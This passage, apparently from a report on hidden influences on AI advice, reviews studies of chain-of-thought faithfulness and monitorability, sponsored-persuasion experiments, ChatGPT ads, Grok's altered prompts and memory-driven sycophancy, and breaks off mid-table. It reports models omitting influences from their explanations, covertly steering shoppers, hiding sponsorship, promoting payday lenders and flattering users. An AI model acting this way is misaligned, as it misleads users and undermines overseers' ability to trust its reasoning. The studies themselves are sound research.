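If the answer omits an influence, the colleague could ask about it. Mehta (2026) tested this in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a study of 9,154 trials with 11 models in December 2025. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the planted hint in 20.7% of trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints and been influenced by them, they acknowledged in 99.4% of cases that they had noticed hints.

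The 20.7% is not comparable with the scores above, because Mehta counted every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it. A model that works out the right answer and does not mention a wrong hint has not misreported its reasons. The 99.4% is also weak evidence, because the hint was still in the conversation when the model was asked about it, and the model could have found it by rereading. A "yes" therefore does not show that the model noticed the hint while answering, let alone that the hint decided the answer.

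Mehta also changed the instructions. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they reported hints (21.8%). Telling them to check each question for hints and report any they found raised the rate to 100% in the main experiment. But models given this instruction also reported a hint 68.2% of the time when the question contained none. The instruction also cut accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models 23.7 points more likely to follow the hints. If the colleague told the agent to declare everything that might have influenced it, the manager could get a list that includes the March entry along with influences that never existed.

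In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues planted text in the chain of thought itself. They asked three open-weight models for lists with a predictable item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Across 50 such requests, the expected item appeared in over 99% of lists. The researchers then started the model's thinking text with a reason to leave that item out and let the model continue. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as a declared hatred of humans. With these planted reasons, the expected item appeared in 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the kind of reason. The text in a chain of thought can therefore change the answer, rather than only explain it afterwards.

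When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the planted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies if it was extreme, and in 14.2% to 70.9% if it was plausible. They often gave other reasons, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. These rates may be too low because the researchers may have included lists that still named the item. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question only when the list had changed, but they report 30,000 follow-ups for 30,000 altered runs. Including unchanged lists would affect DeepSeek-R1 most, since it kept the item in 26% of lists after extreme reasons and in 44% after plausible ones. Still, each model repeated plausible reasons much more often than extreme ones, which suggests that a reason's content affects whether the model repeats it.

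### Summaries and hidden reasoning

Researchers can read the full chain of thought of open-weight models, but the companies behind many leading commercial models withhold it. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, and the newest Claude models return no thinking text unless developers request it. Several of these models can also refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI provides summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

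In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels at which people might examine a model's reasoning: its internal computation, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation in the interface or report. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. A summary may drop the hedges, abandoned attempts and corrections that a reader most needs, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

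In the hinge case, the raw text might show that the agent doubted last year's price for supplier B, leaned towards B anyway, then read the March entry and switched to A. A summary could reduce this to "compared the suppliers on price and delivery and chose A", which would be true but would omit the doubt and the reason for the switch. Li and colleagues argue that summaries can leave out such details, but they did not measure how often this happens. Anthropic maintains that its summaries preserve the key ideas. A summary may well be good enough for finding a mistake in a calculation, but it can more easily miss a single note that tipped a close decision.

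This complicates any test of newer models. Anthropic wrote in its reports on the Claude 4 and 4.5 models that hint tests had become uninformative because the models rarely followed hints any more. An informal replication in 2026 found that the thirty models tested still followed them. Newer Claude models followed wrong hints less often than those Chen and colleagues tested, but still often enough to measure. All thirty models reported using wrong hints more often than they reported using right ones, which fits the asymmetry in the logic puzzles. The gap shrank but remained after the researchers removed questions that a model could get right on another try. Automated research software did much of the work, so the details need independent checking.

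For the newer Claude models in that group, and for all the GPT and Gemini models, the judge could read only a summary of the chain of thought. If the summary omits the hint, the test can't show whether the raw chain of thought omitted it too or the summarising model dropped it. The summaries OpenAI released for the newest GPT models in the replication rarely mentioned the hints those models followed. A developer who has to rely on these summaries has the same problem whichever model left out the hint, but a researcher can't tell from them whether the model's own reasoning is faithful.

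### What counts as reporting a hint

Changing the judge can move a score as much as changing the model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A set of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgment of the hint in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three models reviewed the cases that the patterns had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought treated the hint as a reason for the answer, and found that it did in 69.7% of cases.

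Most of the disagreement concerned the professor hints. The patterns and panel together passed 97.3% of those cases, while Sonnet passed 53.9%. A model might note in its chain of thought that the professor favours D, work through the chemistry, and settle on D. It mentions the professor but gives the chemistry as its reason. Whether that account is faithful depends on whether the model would have reached D from the chemistry alone, which nobody can tell from the text. The two methods also ranked the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the patterns and panel and seventh with Sonnet.

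The same problem affects comparisons across studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in 2025, and in Young's runs it scored 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the judge. The prompts and model versions also differed, so the rise is not evidence that R1 became more faithful. In the informal replication, Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgments in R1's transcripts than the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 did, and R1's score with Claude 3 Opus as judge was close to the original 39%.

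| Study | Cases counted | What passed as a report | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Answers that moved to the hint, corrected for chance | The chain of thought mentions using the hint | 25% and 39% |
| Young, 12 models | Answers that moved to the hint | A judge finds that the hint served as a reason | 39.7% to 89.9% by model |
| Young, keyword study | Wrong answers that matched the hint | A keyword appears in the final answer | 32.8% |
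| Mehta | All trials with a hint, followed or not | A related word or phrase appears in the response | 20.7% |
| Hao and colleagues | Replies to a question about a missing item | The reply gives the planted reason as the model's own | 1.0% to 70.9% by model and reason |

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false, because a model computes many things in parallel and any explanation in ordinary language has to compress them. They ran the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then put the failed explanations through other tests. In one, they erased the content of a single reasoning step from the model's weights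 and checked whether the answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations they could examine contained a step whose erasure changed the answer.

They also tested whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. Their measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k explanations for a hinted answer mentions the hint. For the professor hint, it rose to nearly 0.9 with 16 explanations from gemma-3-4b but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. For hints in metadata or in black squares beside an option, extra attempts made almost no difference. Zaman and Srivastava infer that many omissions of the professor hint reflect incompleteness, while omissions of the other hints are genuine failures.

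The first inference is weaker than the second. A model that occasionally mentions a hint will score higher with more attempts. If each explanation has a 15% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%. So the model can mention the hint, but 85% of people who receive one explanation would not learn about it. A colleague with access to the agent could use this result by asking for 16 explanations and reading them all, but the manager could not.

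Their other argument concerns how a hint affects the answer, which it may do directly or by changing the written reasoning. To separate the two, researchers can give the model the question without the hint, together with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was there. If the answer still changes, the reasoning carries some of the hint's influence. Zaman and Srivastava found such an effect even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. Newell and Shanks raised the same possibility about the stockings. The March entry might lead the agent to write that supplier A is a reliable partner, and that sentence might then determine its recommendation. A reader could challenge the claim and ask for evidence, but nothing in the text would lead them to the March entry.

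In the published version of their paper, Zaman and Srivastava extend the work to reasoning models. They claim only that failing to mention a hint is not enough to prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful. That seems right, but an explanation that omits the deciding factor can still mislead the manager, whether one calls it unfaithful or incomplete.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

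A model can use a clue like "the answer is D" without writing anything about it. METR expected harder clues to be more likely to leave traces, because a model would have to work them out in its chain of thought. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange that gave the answer to a maths problem as the solution to a brainteaser plus 4. In 21,272 runs where the model could not use the clue without written reasoning, they found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

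This standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used, which requires the model to mention the clue. A chain of thought that worked through the clue's arithmetic would pass even if it gave a false source for the numbers. Under the stricter standard, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. To get the models to use the clues often enough to study, METR also used an unnatural prompt, which may have encouraged them to mention the clues more than usual.

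METR then tested whether a reader could tell that something was wrong even when the chain of thought never mentioned the clue. They gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well with clues so easy that the model being tested did not need to write anything about them. An answer to a very hard maths problem is suspicious when the chain of thought contains no derivation.

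Other kinds of error are harder to spot. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three models some computer code, another model's analysis of its security flaws, and the reference answer. The panel had to sort the analyses into correct, partly correct and incorrect. It sorted 42% of the main model's analyses correctly, while labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Of 34 incorrect analyses across three models, it labelled only 4 incorrect. The panel had all the information it needed but still accepted arguments that sounded expert. A purchasing recommendation probably falls somewhere between these cases. The manager can check a certificate, but a plausible paragraph about why supplier A is the better partner has no missing derivation that would reveal an error.

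Chains of thought also may not stay as informative as they were in METR's experiments. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's result is also least reassuring for influences like the March entry. "Supplier A was easy to deal with" needs no decoding, so a model can act on it without writing about it, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without carrying the 1. A complicated scheme to favour a partner would probably leave more traces in the chain of thought than a short friendly note.

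## Instructions from the operator: a sponsored bookshop and Grok's system prompt

The hinge agent's system prompt includes the line "Prefer suppliers in our partner programme". This line is as short as the March entry, and a model can follow it just as easily without mentioning it. But because the operator earns money from the line, it may not want the agent to mention this instruction. The hint tests looked only at what models wrote. Researchers need human participants to find out whether a commercial instruction changes what people choose, and whether they notice.

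### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran such an experiment with 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it afterwards. One in five of the books they saw was sponsored, and a random draw decided which. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored.

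The five groups differed in how the shop promoted the sponsored books.

| Group | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | Listed them first on each page of results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement | Showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Told the model to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
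| Chat, disclosed persuasion | Did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, hidden persuasion | Told the model to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When the shop only listed sponsored books first, the share of people who picked one did not differ significantly between search and chat. Instructing the model to persuade raised that share by 34.4 points compared with only listing sponsored books first in the chat, so it changed the outcome for at least a third of the participants. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

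The detection figures are average scores, not the share of people who saw through the promotion. After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who had then named the books they thought the shop had favoured, and their score was the proportion of those books that were sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. In the persuasion group, 22.3% noticed something and scored 80.1% on average, so the average for the whole group was 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). Most people in that group noticed nothing, but those who did notice something usually named the right books. When the model hid its persuasion, only 14.6% noticed any bias or steering.

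The zero scores make the 35.1% for the disclosed group hard to interpret. Someone who read the labels and thought the promotion was fair because the shop had announced it might have reported no bias, and so scored zero despite knowing which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels without connecting them with bias in the assistant's advice.

### Why the label changed so little

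With a warning and labels, the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points, from 61.2% to 55.5%. The fall was not statistically significant, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, based on the published standard errors and without correcting for multiple comparisons. Salvi and colleagues had designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points. They also recruited the labelled group in February and the unlabelled one in January, so the two samples may have differed slightly in other ways. Even with a 12-point fall, nearly half the participants would have chosen a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the assistant described all the books neutrally.

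The model's descriptions of the books suggest why. Salvi and colleagues had three other models classify the persuasive techniques in each description, after checking this method against human readers. In the persuasion group, the assistants wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They also used caveats or discouraging language 55 percentage points more often for unsponsored books. Outright false claims in favour of sponsored books were rare. Giving the other books caveats or only a flat description was most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. This does not prove that the caveats changed people's minds, because the models chose when to use them, and something in some conversations may have led to both the caveats and the choice.

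A "Sponsored" label identifies the book that the shop wants to sell, but readers can't tell from it that the assistant has been less generous to the others. Adding the labels also barely changed the assistants' techniques, except that some assistants now presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. In the hinge case, the agent might write that supplier B "has a limited record with large orders". That could be true, and the manager could even confirm it, but the manager could not tell from a partner label on supplier A that the agent had looked for drawbacks only in B.

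Salvi and colleagues also tested how much people valued their choices by offering them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers then revealed the experiment and the sponsored books, and let everyone decide again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the chat group with placement alone, and by 1.2 points in the search group, where the drop was not significant.

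Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had really convinced people. The 5-point fall is small as a share of all participants, but only about a third had kept their book in the first place, so it amounts to roughly one in seven of those who had. The test is also weak evidence about harm, because the shop chose its sponsored books at random. They were on average as good as the others, so someone steered towards one had no particular reason to regret it. A partner programme that charges suppliers for membership might instead attract those with the widest profit margins.

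The experiment measured what a shop can achieve by telling a model to persuade, not how often shops do this. Participants made one cheap choice in a session of about eleven minutes, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. A buyer signing a three-year contract for hinges has more reason and more time to check. But a real advertiser could promote products to the people most likely to want them, which might work better than promoting random books.

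### When the sponsored option costs more

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, examined cases where favouring the sponsor costs the user money. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants with a system prompt that encouraged them to favour certain airlines but did not require it. When a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, the model could choose between two comparable flights, and the sponsored one was almost twice as expensive. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

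Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64.1% of the time) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6%). A customer who mentioned their job in passing could not have known that it affected the recommendation.

In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and when they did, they failed to make the sponsorship clear about 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 omitted it at least 95% of the time, although it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had asked for. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. If the system prompt influenced the recommendation, an answer that omits the sponsorship has both problems introduced by the hinge example. It leaves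 out a cause of the recommendation and a fact the customer would need to judge it.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. It says in one place that Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to poorer customers 27% of the time and in another that it never did, so results for single models should be read with caution. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a partial replication, supports the general pattern. It reports rates from 17% to 81% across ten open-weight models, with an average of 47%.

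The replication also had the same problem with judges as hint tests. When Maier and colleagues first counted undisclosed sponsorship, they found it in only 3% of cases, because the judge could read the model's reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The customer would not have seen those words. After they removed the reasoning, the GPT-4o judge found undisclosed sponsorship in 33% of all replies, while an open-weight judge found it in 5% of the same replies.

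Maier and colleagues then tested whether customers could counter this by adding a request of at most thirty tokens. It asked the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one. For the ten open-weight models, the average rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. For two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero. A system prompt instruction to serve only the customer had less effect on GPT-4o, one of those two models, reducing its rate from 45% to 26%.

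The paper's title credits the table, but the request also included a rule to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. A different request with that rule but no table worked almost as well, at 2.4% for the open-weight models, so the rule may explain most of the effect. It suits flights that differ mainly in price, but a buyer who also cares about quality and reliability cannot so easily decide by one rule. The colleague could still ask the hinge agent for a table of all suppliers, with prices, dates and certificates, and forward it to the manager. The table would make it easier to see how far apart A and B are, but it would not show that B's price was last year's unless the agent said so, and it might leave out supplier C.

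Both teams also tested a sponsor that could do serious harm. A user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, whose short-term loans are very expensive. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 did so in at most 1% of trials, while the other models they tested did so in at least 60%. Maier and colleagues counted promotion in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open-weight models they tested, but their keyword search counted any reply containing "payday loan", even one advising against it. They estimate from 30 replies that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but that sample is too small to establish the figure.

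### Auditing an agent for commission

An operator could use the same approach to test its own agent. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a method for online travel agencies, which earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. The audit presents a simulated traveller with the same travel package twice, first with a message written by a sales model that has information about the commission, then with a plain factual template. A second model reads each message as the traveller and rates the package on fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed rule then combines these ratings with the traveller's budget and how much the package is worth to them beyond its price, and decides whether they accept. In the main setting, the ratings can shift the package's perceived value by no more than 5% of the budget.

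In the audit, travellers accepted more packages after the sales message. With Qwen-14B as the reader, they accepted 11 more over 143 pairs, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. With Llama-3.1-8B, they accepted 5 more, a difference of 3.50 points, which was not significant until Liu extended the test to 270 pairs.

Liu suggests that a compliance report could state this as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 paired sessions. Liu chose cases close enough to the threshold for a message to change the decision, so a board would be wrong to read the figure as 7.7% of ordinary customers. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the commission from that of persuasive wording, so some of the effect might remain if the agent promoted every package equally. Models play both the seller and the traveller, so the audit has not yet shown how real customers would react. An operator could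 still use the paired design by running its agent with and without the commission instruction on a random sample of real requests and reporting how often the recommendation changed.

### Ads in ChatGPT

ChatGPT, the largest chatbot with advertising, works differently from the bookshop, according to its owner, OpenAI. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it promised to keep them out of the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people what to buy. The test began in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), a Romanian page carrying the announcement in English, promises that ads do not influence answers and always appear separately, with a clear label. OpenAI matches ads to the topic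 of the conversation, the user's past chats and their previous responses to ads. The personal context that shapes the answer can therefore also help to select the ad, although advertisers don't see it.

ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly, and by the end of August it was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers since launch. Ads still appear only on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*.

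Ad formats are also changing. Reuters reports that OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers in September. In October the company announced a visual format that appears alongside generated images. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. A labelled box below an answer is easy to tell apart from the answer, but a sponsored agent might be closer to the bookshop's assistant, which both advised and sold, depending on how OpenAI designs it.

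Outsiders can check where ChatGPT's ads appear. The marketing firm SE Ranking ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads on 25.94% of them, always below the answer, according to Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. The firm also found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts, although OpenAI's February announcement had ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. OpenAI may have changed the rule since, or may not count every commercial question about healthcare as sensitive, so this may not be a breach. But the discrepancy is specific enough for a journalist or regulator to ask about.

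It is much harder to check that ads do not influence answers. SE Ranking found that only 4.44% of answers mentioned the brand advertised below them, and Search Engine Land infers that buying an ad does not seem to make a mention more likely. That inference needs a comparison with how often ChatGPT would mention the same brands if they did not advertise. If that rate were 2%, for example, advertising would have more than doubled the mentions.

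An advertiser could make that comparison without OpenAI's help. It could switch its campaign on and off in randomly chosen weeks while someone put the same questions to ChatGPT many times and counted how often the answers named the advertiser. If mentions rose in the weeks with ads, that would be evidence against OpenAI's claim. But the test would miss some kinds of influence. Answers might become less critical of advertisers without naming them more often, or encourage buying in general. A later model might also learn from data on which conversations earned money. To rule those out, an auditor would need to see what information reaches the model during both training and use.

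None of the assurances OpenAI has offered so far involves such an audit. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But in the bookshop, every chat group rated the experience more highly than the search group did, including the groups whose assistant was steering them, so user satisfaction is not evidence that the answers are independent. OpenAI is also working with two advertising-measurement firms, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science. According to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026), their evaluations are meant to help advertisers understand where their ads appear. Those evaluations can keep ads out of unsuitable conversations, but they don't test whether the advice is independent.

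A company's promise about its own ads also does not cover promotion that outsiders plant in web pages or that tool owners include in their tools' results. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for paid content in tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. They found signs of advertising on only 0.57% of the 101,363 servers they could examine. But only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they found carried an explicit sponsored label, and the user sees that label only if the model passes it on. They propose marking each ad in a standard way, so that the user's software would display the marking whatever the model wrote. A similar arrangement for the hinge agent would show the partner programme beside supplier A's name even if the agent did not mention it.

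### Grok's changed prompt

Instructions in a system prompt can also be political, and someone can add them without the operator's authorisation. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, replies to posts on his social network, X. On 14 May 2025, it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The Guardian reported that Grok told some users its creators had instructed it to accept the claims as real. xAI then announced that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

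People noticed because the replies were out of place. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would have been much harder to detect, because each answer would have seemed relevant. The hinge operator's instruction is also harder to detect, because it affects only answers about suppliers.

Grok's own account of its instructions turned out to be at least partly right, but users could not have known that when they read it. A model can repeat its system prompt because the text is in its context, but it can also make up a plausible instruction to explain its odd behaviour. Asking had worked better in February 2025, when users got Grok to display its instructions and found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

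After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It also said it would set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock and stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

Two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model received its input. It said that for 16 hours this code had added outdated instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Because software can add instructions to the main prompt, a reader can't tell from the published file alone which instructions the model received.

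### Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 the next day, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced this on his blog that week. He asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. The interface showed that it had searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. It then answered "Israel".

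Willison also asked Grok 4 for its system prompt. The text it returned included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Neither that text nor any instruction xAI had published mentioned Musk's views. Willison's best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He got a different result when he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

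xAI soon gave a similar explanation. According to the company, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with them. xAI changed the prompt to say that answers should come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. This was an instruction to stop doing something that no published instruction had told it to do.

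The list of searches revealed the behaviour; the one-word answer alone would not have. Because the software recorded the searches as they happened, the list was better evidence than an account the model wrote afterwards. It showed that Grok had consulted Musk's posts, but not that the posts had determined the answer. Finding that out would have required rerunning the question without the posts, as in the test of the March entry.

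### What a published prompt shows

A published prompt shows readers the exact wording of the operator's standing instructions. If the operator also keeps old versions public, readers can see when a line was added or removed. Researchers with access to the same model can measure the influence of a line such as "Prefer suppliers in our partner programme", just as they could for the March entry. Other readers could at least ask about the partner programme, which they would not otherwise know existed.

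They would still have to trust that the published text is the one in use. An employee who could bypass review, as xAI said happened in May 2025, could presumably also bypass publication. An independent auditor could compare the published file with the text the model receives, at random times and for random users, but publication alone does not provide that check. The file also leaves out whatever the software adds for a particular request, such as stored memories, search results and tool descriptions, so it would not include the March entry or the old price for supplier B.

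A prompt also can't show what a model learned in training. Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk seems to have come from what the model had learned about itself and its owner, without any instruction. An operator could also promote a product without written instructions. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) describes a system that identifies the neurons associated with particular brands and adjusts their activity to make the model recommend an advertiser more strongly, with advertisers paying for different strengths. This is a research proposal, and nothing suggests that a commercial chatbot uses it. But a company that did could publish its actual system prompt without mentioning any sponsors.

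Few large developers publish their prompts. Anthropic has published dated versions of the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025. Both publications have had gaps. In 2025, Willison pointed out that Anthropic's published text left out the instructions for tools such as web search, which were long and affected how Claude used its sources. In mid-2025, neither OpenAI nor Google regularly published the full prompts for ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI does publish its Model Spec, which helps readers judge whether an answer followed the company's rules but does not contain the instructions ChatGPT received in a particular conversation.

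These publications cover the developers' own chatbots. They don't include the system prompts that other companies, such as the hinge agent's operator, write when they build agents on Claude, Grok or GPT. Unless a law or contract requires the operator to disclose the partner programme, the manager's best chance of learning about it is to have the colleague ask the operator whether any supplier pays to be recommended.

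## Memory and documents: advice shaped by past conversations and planted text

Asking the operator about its partner programme would not reveal the March entry, which came from one of the colleague's own earlier sessions. Web pages and attached documents can also introduce text that neither the operator nor the colleague wrote, and some companies and researchers have written such text specifically to influence models that read it.

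### How an entry gets from one session into another

Memory works in three steps. The software writes an entry during one session and retrieves it in a later one, and the model then generates an answer with the entry in its context. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put this into two lines:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the store of entries, and U is whatever the user types or attaches in the first session. The writing step W selects what to keep and adds it to the store, which becomes M′. In a later session, the user types something new, U′. The retrieval step R selects entries from M′, and the model G produces the answer y from U′ and those entries.

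The March conversation is U, and it drops out after the first line. Only the entry that W extracted from it remains. If the March job was an order for twelve drawer knobs, the entry "Supplier A was easy to deal with" omits that detail, so the model has no basis for giving the entry less weight when asked about a three-year contract.

Products save and retrieve memories differently. In ChatGPT the model saves an entry by calling a memory tool, while other systems use a separate program that monitors the conversation. Some systems retrieve only entries close in meaning to the new question, while others do not select entries at all. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that system prompts extracted by users suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation. If so, any of those memories can affect any answer.

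An entry must get through all three steps to affect an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software saves a remark 90% of the time and retrieves a saved remark in 60% of the later sessions where it might be relevant, and that a retrieved remark changes the answer half the time. The remark then changes 27% of the answers in relevant sessions (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5). The earlier test of the March entry, which gave an influence of 0.40, covered only the last step because the entry was already in the context.

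### Agreement with a familiar user

Models tend to tell users what they would like to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a real history with a user makes this worse. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models to judge ten personal conflicts adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

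Each model answered with no context, with a student's past conversations, and with a short memory profile distilled from them. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
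| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the details about the user. The result for Llama is less reliable than the others because the researchers had to leave out the 38% of students' conversations for which the model produced gibberish.

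Personal content seems to make models more agreeable than conversation length does, though length may also matter. Gemini and Llama became more agreeable, by 9 and 15 points, after a long run of conversations that contained nothing about the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested the effect of length by adding 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation with no personal content, and the rate of inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points on average. A profile on its own raised the rate in all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21 points. In 13 of them, the rate was higher after conversation that revealed a persona than after conversation about science and technology. However, the study tried only one length, and the average could hide models that do respond to length.

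A conversation history can also slant an explanation without making it flattering. Jain and colleagues had two of the models explain policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's history, and asked the students how well each explanation matched their own views. The history made no significant difference by itself, but when the model could infer a student's politics from it, the explanations moved towards the student's views by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Someone who forwards such an explanation may think it is balanced because it agrees with them.

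Persistence also sways models. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), a user kept objecting for ten turns, and the models became significantly more likely to take the user's side. Objections that drew heavily on personal experience were more effective than generic ones, but lightly personalised objections were not. If the colleague had argued for supplier A until the agent gave in, the manager could receive the same sentence as if the agent had recommended A at once.

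### Stored facts in the wrong place

*PersistBench* tests whether models use memories only when they should. Each of its 500 cases pairs a question with 4 to 16 memories about an invented user. In 200 cases, the memories include facts from another part of the user's life that should not affect the answer. In another 200, they record a belief or trait of the user, but the question calls for an objective answer. The last 100 contain a memory that the model should use, and the model fails if it overlooks it.

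| | Facts from another part of life | The user's beliefs or traits | A memory the model should use |
|---|---|---|---|
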